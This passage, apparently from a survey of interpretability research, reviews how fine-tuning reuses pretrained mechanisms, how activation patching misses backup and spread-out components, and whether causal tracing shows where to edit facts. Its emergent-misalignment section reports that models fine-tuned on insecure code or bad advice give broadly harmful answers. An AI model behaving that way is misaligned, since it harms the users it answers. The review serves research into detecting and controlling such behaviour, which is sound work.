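Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, describe a change that is added on top of existing mechanisms but is not localized. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, to prefer non-toxic text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

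Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Before the DPO training, the researchers had identified 128 neurons whose vectors pointed most strongly towards toxic language. Training barely changed these vectors. Every weight matrix and vector in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart in the original model (1 means the same direction). But the toxic neurons activated less, because training had moved the residual stream away from the region that activates them.

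Much of this movement came from inactive neurons in earlier layers. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron typically has a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero. To use made-up numbers, suppose its activation is −0.1 and training changes its vector by −0.01 along the direction that leads away from toxicity. The change adds −0.1 × −0.01 = 0.001 in that direction, and 4,000 such neurons would add 4. Patching the neurons one at a time would probably miss the effect because each contributes so little.

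DPO's weight changes were spread across the layers, but editing seven toxic neurons that DPO had barely altered reversed its effect on toxicity. Multiplying the input weights of those neurons by 10 raised toxicity to 0.458, about its level before training.

Lee and colleagues conjecture that DPO spreads its changes because it penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it might make larger, more concentrated changes, like the wrappers Jain and colleagues describe.

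The apparent size of a change also depends on how it is measured. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.96. When the same activations were passed through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557. Fine-tuning had apparently changed which features were active. That doesn't necessarily mean it built new ones, because an existing autoencoder represents every change using the features it already has.

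### Switching on heads from pretraining

More recent work has separated the switch from the mechanism in full-sized chat models. These models often abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one, such as by writing "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced this behaviour in multiple-choice tests in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. In three models, they reset eight attention heads to the outputs they had produced without the hint. This reversed 69–92% of the changed answers, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

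Most of the pretrained models already followed hints when the questions came as plain text. They rarely did so in chat format, mainly because they could hardly answer any questions there. After Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without hints, it began to follow hints in chat format at least as often as a version that other developers had fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads that mattered in Meta's own chat model undid 54–73% of the changed answers.

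The researchers also copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for these heads into chat models, which still followed hints at almost the same rate. So the heads that patching identifies produce much of the behaviour, but those weights do not explain how the chat model differs from the pretrained one. If a researcher trained a model to follow hints with 200 conversations and then scored methods on finding the eight heads, they would be finding a mechanism that pretraining had built.

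Reusing an existing mechanism can also make a planted behaviour broader than intended. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained small models on two copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one. Models with less separate circuits for the two tasks tended to wrongly refuse the other task more often.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) then produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites their work as evidence that a single rank-one adapter can be enough to cause the effect.

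A single rank-one adapter is localized to one layer and has only one input direction and one output direction, so it can add very little new mechanism. If such an adapter can make a model misaligned on many subjects, most of the mechanism that produces the misaligned answers must already be in the model.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that separate fine-tunes converge on the same direction in activation space, and that they could use this direction to control the misaligned behaviour. They also investigated why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't simply learn to give bad medical advice. To obtain a model that had learned only this, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects:

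loss = error on the bad advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities are from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then compared this narrow solution with the general one that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

Their measure of efficiency was how low the error could get for a given size of weight change. They multiplied each trained adapter by a range of factors and recorded the error on the training data at each size. Even when each solution was at its best size, the general one had the lower error. To measure stability, they mixed random noise into the adapter:

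x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

In this formula, x is the trained adapter, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the share of noise. With ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y, which is the same size as x if y is. The narrow solution's error rose faster as ε increased. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model also became generally misaligned.

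The general direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for text like that used in pretraining, which suggests that the model learns it easily during fine-tuning because pretraining had already made it important. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds a different kind of evidence. The activations that test questions produced before the narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards.

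More than one component may produce the misalignment, even when models converge on one direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the medical, financial and sports data, using rank-32 adapters on its attention and MLP matrices. For each fine-tuned model, they patched one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far the activations moved towards the misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

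They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs and counted misaligned answers:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top five heads matter, but they are only part of the mechanism. Putting them into the original model produced only about 22% of the full shift towards the misalignment direction for the medical model, and about half for the other two. Haseeb and Tahir point out that head outputs include the effects of changes in earlier layers, so the experiment doesn't locate the weight changes responsible. The answers came from nine prompts, and all three models started from the same original model, which may be why they shared heads.

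Researchers disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that minor features of the training data, such as response length, strongly affected whether misalignment appeared and how easily further training removed it. It also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. The shared direction may therefore be specific to the datasets and models in which it was found, rather than a general feature of narrow fine-tuning.

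### What would show that a mechanism is new?

To show that fine-tuning built a new mechanism, researchers have to rule out that it reused an existing one. The original model should fail at the task even in a format it can handle, which is why Gupta and colleagues also tested pretrained models in plain text. The components that matter after training should not already do the same job in the original model, and disabling them should harm the new ability more than disabling similar components does.

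In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies found that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms because they chose tasks the models could do before fine-tuning. For their own experiments, Wang, Hu and colleagues picked mathematical tasks with low starting accuracy. For example, full fine-tuning raised accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 from 18.3% to 79.2%. At a series of checkpoints, they used a version of edge attribution patching to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections, or edges.

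For each interval between checkpoints, Wang and colleagues counted the edges that had entered or left the circuit and divided by the number in the initial circuit. They averaged these fractions to get a change rate. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges, and 300 change in one interval and 100 in the next, the change rate is the average of 30% and 10%, or 20%. They did the same for nodes (heads and MLP blocks). Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, and they conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by rewiring existing components.

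This comparison is weaker than it seems. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so the set of nodes can stay the same while many edges change. An edge near the cutoff can also drop out and return without any change in the mechanism. The researchers judged each circuit by how well it reproduced the performance of the model it came from. A circuit that reproduces a failing model's performance is not a mechanism for solving the task, so the differences between the early and late circuits don't show whether the parts needed for arithmetic were already there.

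The edge changes did help identify good layers to train. Wang and colleagues gave higher-rank adapters to the five layers with the most edge changes, and accuracy on the same addition and subtraction task reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% with five random layers.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) go further in *Thinking Sparks!*, claiming that training models to reason creates new specialized attention heads. They compared circuits before and after training and counted a head as new if it appeared only in the later circuit. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) added many new heads, while reinforcement learning added few and mostly made better use of existing ones.

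Disabling the new heads in a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the version with 7 billion weights, disabling the new heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. In a different model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, disabling about ten new heads brought its scores close to zero. But disabling heads from a trivia circuit did the same to the smaller distilled model, so a collapse like this may just mean that the model is broken.

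Park and colleagues found the circuits by contrasting the typical openings of each model's answers, such as "To determine" for the original and "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model. Some of the new heads may therefore help choose a style of opening and have little to do with solving the problem.

A model can learn a new task quickly because it reuses an existing mechanism or because it has spare capacity, so training speed alone doesn't show reuse. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained small networks on subtraction after they had learned addition. Learning subtraction took 1,410 passes through the data from scratch, 640 from a network with a concentrated addition circuit, and 1,540 from one with a distributed circuit. Much of the concentrated network's advantage came from neurons that addition had left almost unused.

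*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves mathematically that fine-tuning can build something new in a simple two-layer network. The network can gain a neuron for a feature that was missing from its pretraining while keeping the features it had already learned. The proof does not establish how often this happens in language models.

Among transformers, the clearest candidate for a new mechanism comes from the compiled models of Jain and colleagues. They took a transformer compiled from a program that counts one letter and fine-tuned it to count another. At a low learning rate, the attention heads kept attending to the old letter. At a higher rate, and without a shortcut in the data, the attention pattern changed. They knew what the original model could compute because they had written its program, and nobody has a comparable account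 of what a pretrained language model can compute.

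## How spread out are naturally learned mechanisms, and what does that do to activation patching?

The mechanisms that researchers have traced in pretrained language models usually involve many components, some of which can take over when others fail. Both are problems for activation patching, which normally tests one component at a time. But some natural mechanisms look compact. Most of this evidence concerns causal location, meaning which components' activations matter, rather than which weights store the behaviour.

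### The indirect object circuit

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how it completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of such prompts, and the average difference across all prompts is 3.56.

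The researchers found a circuit of 26 heads with seven roles. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" appears twice, and previous token heads and induction heads together detect this by another route. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to turn attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while negative name mover heads lower its score. Backup name mover heads do not normally copy the name to the output, but start to if the name mover heads fail.

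Wang and colleagues discovered the backups while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages from sentences about unrelated people, which removed the information about "Mary". The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now copied the name. The researchers counted the eight most influential of these heads as backups.

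The circuit isn't very local by number of components, since its 26 heads are 18% of the model's total. The researchers report 1.1% because they count a head separately at each token position. The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, even though the task depends on them. Knocking out any single block after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of those blocks made the model unable to do the task.

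### When either of two components can supply the answer

A name mover and its backup resemble an OR gate, which gives the right output if either input is right. In a numerical version of an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, components A and B each have the value 1 if they carry the right answer and 0 if they don't, and the output is the larger of the two.

| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
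| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with B corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with B restored | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Corrupting either component alone has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0, so neither appears to matter. Restoring either one has a normalized effect of (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1, so both appear to matter. But the two restored effects add up to 2, twice the total effect, and neither result shows that A and B are alternatives. A researcher has to corrupt them together to learn that.

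*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that most circuit discovery methods corrupt components and therefore cannot fully recover OR gates.

A backup can be even harder to find if it is dormant, carrying the answer only when A does not. In the clean run, A is 1 and B is 0. Corrupting A activates B, so the output stays at 1, and corrupting B changes nothing. The restoration test also misses B, because it copies B's clean value of 0 into the corrupted run, and the output stays at 0.

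*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers score components one at a time in the intact model. The paper's method removes a known part of the circuit and then measures how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining component. In the example, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 once A is gone, so B scores 1 − 0 = 1.

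On GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Given a random backup head and a random other head, the new method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that scored heads in the intact model. Hidden backups are probably not unique to GPT-2 small, because when Gong and colleagues tried the method on eight other models, adding the heads it selected improved circuits more than adding random heads. However, the method only works if researchers already know which part of the circuit the backups replace.

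### Self-repair in larger models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout.

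They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how the later layers' direct contributions to the predicted word's logit changed. For middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. If a middle layer contributes 1.0 to the logit, replacing its output would lower the logit by only about 0.3, so a researcher who judged the layer by that drop would badly underestimate its contribution.

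Some of the compensation came from later attention layers, which contributed more. The rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the most likely word. Once the earlier layer no longer raised that score, these blocks lowered it less. This makes the output look repaired, even though the MLP blocks aren't a second copy of the missing mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works more like this than like a switch that turns on after damage. They weakened a component's signal by degrees and measured the contribution of components further downstream. They found that the contribution of a downstream component r was roughly a straight line:

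E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here λ is the strength of the upstream signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The slope γ_r is the change in r's contribution per unit of λ, and own_r is r's contribution when there is no signal. Suppose own_r is 0.2 and γ_r is −0.5. In the intact model, r contributes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so it opposes the answer. If a researcher removes the upstream signal, r contributes 0.2, which is 0.5 more than before, although r still follows the same rule.

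One test of this rule used four chat models with 7–9 billion weights, which judged whether statements were true. Of 81 downstream directions, mostly single neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

A straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't rule out backups. A component with an own value of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and gradually takes over as the signal weakens. Whether a component is a dormant backup or usually opposes the answer affects how spread out we take the mechanism to be, because only the backup is a second way of producing the answer.

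Compensation may also become less effective in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the indirect object task in six Pythia models, which share the same training data and range from 410 million to 12 billion weights. They removed heads that retrieve the right name until they had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model compensated for the whole loss, while in the largest about 0.38 logits of it reached the output. On this task, removing a few heads therefore measures their importance more accurately in a large model than in a small one.

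The larger models still had backups, but these were spread over more heads. In the model with 1 billion weights, a single head supplied 90% of the helpful response from other heads, while in the largest model it took 34 heads to supply that share. The number of heads that passed the researchers' test for retrieving names also rose, though not steadily, from 98 of 384 in the smallest model to 389 of 1,440 in the largest, which is roughly a quarter of the heads in both.

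### When many components each contribute a little

Patching can also miss a mechanism that has no backups. Suppose 20 components contribute equally to a behaviour, their effects add up, and the total normalized effect is 1.0. Patching any one of them has an effect of 1.0 / 20 = 0.05, so a researcher who ignores effects smaller than 0.1 would find none of them. The same researcher would find a single component that produced the full effect of 1.0 on its own.

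Automated searches have the same weakness because they also test components or connections separately. With a threshold of 0.1, ACDC, the algorithm introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), could delete all 20 components in turn, because each deletion loses only 0.05, and leave none of the behaviour.

A researcher would notice this mistake when running the remaining circuit. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would recover all 20 components, but would also let in any irrelevant ones whose measured effect exceeded 0.04. A mixed case, in which one component has an effect of 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each, is easier to overlook. With a threshold of 0.1, patching finds only the strong component, and the mechanism looks compact although half of it is missing.

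### Does a task have only one circuit?

More than one circuit in a network may reproduce the same behaviour perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. In the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits.

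The 85 circuits in the small network may not all be separate mechanisms, since many may differ by only a few connections. But if a search returns just one of them, its size is little evidence of how much of the network takes part in the behaviour.

It is unclear what to expect in language models, which are far too large for anyone to list every circuit. In the small networks, Méloux and colleagues counted the ways to pick a circuit and interpret its neurons as logic gates. The median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. It fell when they trained a network on several logic functions at once, although training on more than four made no clear further difference. Language models are much larger than these networks, which might raise the count, but they also learn many more tasks, which might lower it.

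### Natural mechanisms that look compact

Induction heads are the standard example of a compact natural mechanism. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, they raise the probability of B. The mechanism needs only two heads. A previous token head records at B's position that the token before it was A. When A reappears, an induction head uses this record to find B and copy it.

GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit contains two previous-token heads and two induction heads, so even the induction mechanism has copies. The induction heads also do a different job there, passing on the position of the repeated name. So a compact mechanism can be part of a much more spread-out one.

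In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues found strong concentration in individual neurons. In each model, they replaced the activations of one or two MLP neurons with those from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. This removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict, but nearly half remained, as in the mixed case above.

The training method can also affect how compact a circuit is. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared ordinary transformers with ones trained to have few nonzero weights. The models predicted text about equally well, but circuits for the same simple tasks were roughly 16 times larger in the ordinary ones. So ordinary training seems to produce mechanisms much more spread out than the tasks require, and a researcher who plants a circuit using training that favors small circuits may get an unusually easy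 target for activation patching.

### Where models keep memorized text

Language models can recite some passages from their training data word for word, and they usually learn to do so without anyone intending it. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of this ability in GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model. They found 442 paragraphs for which the model, given the first 50 tokens, produced exactly the next 50.

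For each weight, the researchers calculated a gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would affect the probability of the continuation. Memorization involved many components across many layers, but gradients in the lower layers were relatively larger for memorized paragraphs than for other text. One attention head in layer 1, which attended mainly to rare words, stood out. However, the researchers identified different components when they used activation patching.

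The memorized text was much more localized as a target for editing. Stoehr and colleagues trained the model to forget individual paragraphs while changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. After ten steps, it had forgotten more of these paragraphs, and lost less of its other text, than when they trained all the weights. Training a random 0.1% of weights did not work. Changing a small fraction of the weights is therefore enough to disrupt the memory, but other weights may also store it.

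To study memorization, Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second*, mislabeled 15% of the training examples in 12 text classification tasks and fine-tuned four small models until they had memorized the wrong labels. Because this memorization was planted, the experiment tests whether planted mechanisms are localized to particular layers, but it cannot show where models store what they memorize in pretraining.

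The fine-tuned models' memorization of random wrong labels was spread across many layers. Replacing any one layer with the corresponding layer from a model trained on the correct labels usually undid less than 15% of the memorization. In one model, on the two tasks the researchers examined most closely, they had to replace 7–10 of the 12 layers to undo it completely. Early layers generally mattered more than later ones, though the pattern varied by task. Random wrong labels have no pattern that a model can learn, so a single coherent behaviour might be easier to confine to a few layers.

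Dankers and Titov also checked their methods by letting training on the wrong labels change only two layers. Replacing layers almost always identified the right ones, but the layer with the largest gradient was one of the two only slightly more than 60% of the time. The layers that stood out in GPT-Neo 125M are therefore weaker evidence than the successful edits, because they were identified from gradients alone.

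### Do researchers mostly find the compact mechanisms?

Published circuits are a selected sample of what models do. Researchers tend to choose tasks with a clear one-word answer, and their methods discard components with small effects. They may also be less likely to publish when they find hundreds of weak components and no clear explanation. If so, natural mechanisms are typically more spread out than the published circuits suggest, and a method that works on those circuits might fail on most other mechanisms.

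The usual check on a circuit, whether it performs the task as well as the full model, does little to correct this bias. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either is sufficient, either one will pass the check alone. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-2 small. Their 26-head circuit's logit difference differed from the full model's by 0.46. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers differed by only 0.1, so the check would favour the less complete circuit.

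There is some evidence against a strong bias toward small circuits. Researchers used pruning to find circuits in both ordinary and weight-sparse transformers, and the circuits in the ordinary ones were much larger, so searches don't always return a small circuit. Patching can also make a mechanism look more spread out than it is. If a researcher sets a component's output to zero, later components may fail because they rely on its average value, even if that component carries no information about the task. Wang and colleagues used averages instead of zeros partly for this reason.

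One way to test the argument is to remove a proposed circuit and examine the rest of the model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes a statistical test of whether its performance still depends on the original model's. If it does, the circuit lacked some of the information relevant to the task.

Wang and colleagues also checked their circuit for missing components. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and searched for the sets of heads whose removal made the two differ most. The largest difference was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So even this unusually thorough account left out components that can sustain much of the behaviour.

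Comparing planted and natural mechanisms would need a different experiment. Researchers could choose tasks before knowing whether a search would succeed, then report how many components it takes to recover 50%, 80% and 95% of each behaviour, even where the search fails. They could then plant behaviours of similar difficulty in the same model and measure them the same way. If the planted behaviours consistently needed fewer components, that would be direct evidence that they are more localized.

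The experiment would also need a control with a known answer, such as the copy of the indirect object circuit that researchers have trained into another transformer. A second control should have its effect deliberately spread over many components, to check that the search can detect a spread-out mechanism.

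## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell you where to edit it?

If a mechanism that a model learns on its own is spread over many components, researchers may be able to change it in many places, and the best place need not be where patching has the largest effect. They have nevertheless tended to edit a fact where they locate it. Hase and colleagues tested this practice in 2023 and found that a fact's causal location was almost useless for predicting where to edit it. Most later work agrees, but some studies have found that knowing which layers retrieve facts makes edits more thorough.

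### Tracing and editing 652 facts

Hase and colleagues studied GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights. They took about a tenth of CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true facts with false alternatives, and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly.

They located each fact with causal tracing, the form of activation patching that adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer). They then restored clean MLP outputs at one token position, five neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer usually has little effect. The tracing effect for layer 10, for example, comes from restoring layers 8 to 12. They repeated this at every token position and kept the largest effect for each layer.

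Researchers usually edit layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, counting from 1, because the average tracing effect is largest in the early layers. But for many individual facts, the effect was largest in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20.

The researchers then used ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to one MLP layer, to make the model give the false answer. They tried each fact in nine different layers, from the first to the last, and calculated a rewrite score for every edit:

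rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

### What predicted a successful edit

In most layers of GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect in the layer and the rewrite score from editing it there was close to zero. In layer 6, ROME's default for that model, it was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on facts that tracing placed there. The correlation should be positive if tracing shows where to edit a fact.

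Hase and colleagues also tried to predict the rewrite score from the edit layer, the tracing effect or both. They report R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for:

| Prediction based on | R² |
|---|---|
| Edit layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once we know which layer an editor chose, knowing how strongly the fact traces to that layer explains only another 0.1% of the variation.

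The first number is less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every tested layer except the last. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer therefore probably comes from the poor result in layer 28, and scores in the other layers varied too little for tracing to explain much. However, tracing did almost as badly on a harder measure, which tested the edits on paraphrased prompts. There, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, leaving plenty for tracing to explain, but adding tracing raised the total to just 30.3%. The researchers also got similar results with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero.

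Tracing was no guide to the best layer to edit, even for facts with concentrated tracing effects. The researchers tested these facts separately because, if a fact is spread across many layers, an edit to any layer might hit part of it. They picked out 74 facts for which no more than three layers besides the strongest reached half of the strongest layer's effect. For these facts, R² was 0.927 for the edit layer alone and 0.929 with tracing added.

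### Four other editing problems

Causal tracing measures how well the model recovers a true answer from a noisy prompt, while the edits made the model give a false answer to a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues designed four editing problems that resemble tracing more closely, to test whether this mismatch explained the result. In their example, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" and the true answer is "Spain".

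| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added to R² |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Make a false answer, such as "Sweden", more likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noisy | 0.032 |

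They tried four methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five, with a limit on how far each weight could move. The table shows the largest improvement from any of the four. Editing five layers, to match the five that tracing restores, made no clear difference.

Only fact forcing showed a noticeable relation to causal tracing. By comparing the editing problems, the researchers attributed this to the noisy subject that both involve. They ruled out the choice of answer, because true and false answers gave similar results on clean prompts, and the goal of raising a probability, because erasing a fact and amplifying it also gave similar results.

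Even this relation was weak. With five-layer fine-tuning, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variation in fact forcing, and adding the tracing results raised this to 66.6%. With ROME, tracing added only 0.3 percentage points. Someone editing a model would still do better to ignore the traced location and always choose an early or middle layer.

Tracing has been more useful for choosing a token position. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens.

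### Why an edit works where the fact isn't

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. The residual stream is a sum, and a model builds up information about a subject over many layers. Suppose, for example, that layers 16 to 20 each add 1 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit to layer 6 that leads the model to add 10 to the logit of "Paris" would change the answer without removing anything from the later layers. On this account, tracing shows where the model carries a fact, which can differ from where an edit would change the answer. Hase and colleagues still find this surprising, because a transformer's layers aren't interchangeable and later ones depend on the right input from earlier ones.

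*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more specific way for this to happen. It studies patches that replace an activation along only one direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and later components read only the second. The activation is (1, 0) for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for one about the Colosseum. The second coordinate is 0 for both prompts, so the activation does not help the model choose between "Paris" and "Rome".

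Now a researcher patches the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. The two activations measure 1/√2 and −1/√2 along v, so the patch adds

(1/√2 + 1/√2) · v = √2 · v = (1, 1)

and the activation becomes (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value that neither prompt produced, and the model may answer "Paris". The patch has used the difference in the first coordinate, which later components ignore, to activate a dormant direction that can change the answer.

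Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. A rank-one edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which they offer as an explanation for the results of Hase and colleagues. Their result doesn't show how many ROME edits work this way.

When a researcher plants a fact by editing a model, a successful edit shows only that changing the edited site is enough to produce the new answer, not that the model would have stored the fact there if it had learned it from text. A researcher could plant "The Space Needle is in Paris" in layer 6, 13 or 21 of GPT-J with about equal success, so the correct answer to a localization test would depend only on which layer the researcher chose.

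The original mechanism may also survive the edit. If so, the edited model contains a compact planted mechanism for "Paris" and perhaps a more spread-out natural one for "Seattle". A method could pass the test by finding the edited layer and still be unable to find the natural mechanism.

### Is a successful edit evidence of location?

Researchers often reason in the other direction, using editing to confirm a localization. They edit a candidate location and, if behaviour changes as expected, count that as support. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions.

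They first repeated an earlier method. They trained a linear probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. To make the model more truthful, they pushed the output of each selected head along the average difference between true and false answers. They scored the results on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so that a model couldn't do well by avoiding the question. The selected heads did much better than random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

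Wang and Veitch then replaced this simple push with the best edit they could find, by training a rank-one change at those 16 heads to favour true answers over false ones. The trained edit worked about as well as training the attention output matrices throughout the model. But it often worked just as well at the same random heads where the simple push had seemed useless, so the earlier results may not show that truthfulness is localized in the 16 heads.

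They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these heads matched the result of training the whole model, though none of the five had an accurate probe. An edit to a single head is very localized, but several unrelated heads worked equally well, so none of them can be called the location of truthfulness.

The first result conflicts with the later ones because the edits differed in strength. The simple push used the same activation statistics that had selected the heads, so it suited those heads. The trained edit could use any influence a head had on the output. The selected heads still had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model rates given answers instead of writing its own, so they may have a special connection to what the model knows.

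This result covers one behaviour in one model, but a single counterexample shows that successful edits alone can't establish a location. Wang and Veitch argue that a proposed location should at least beat a random alternative. A stronger standard would be to show that the location is necessary for the behaviour, or that no other location works.

### Good edit layers depend more on the model than on the fact

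If tracing where a fact is stored doesn't help with editing it, editors may not need to locate individual facts. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) looks for a single layer in each model that works for editing nearly every fact. It edits each fact in every layer, using an improved version of ROME, and compares the best fixed layer with the best layer for each fact.

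On a dataset of biographies, GPT-2 XL's average rewrite accuracy was 0.890 with the best layer for each fact, 0.826 with the best fixed layer, and only 0.689 with the layer chosen by causal tracing. The 0.064 gap between the first two was one of the larger ones. In most of the other comparisons, which covered five datasets and three models, the fixed layer came within 0.03 of the best layer for each fact. Even these gaps overstate the benefit of choosing a layer for each fact, because the best layer was chosen after every result was known.

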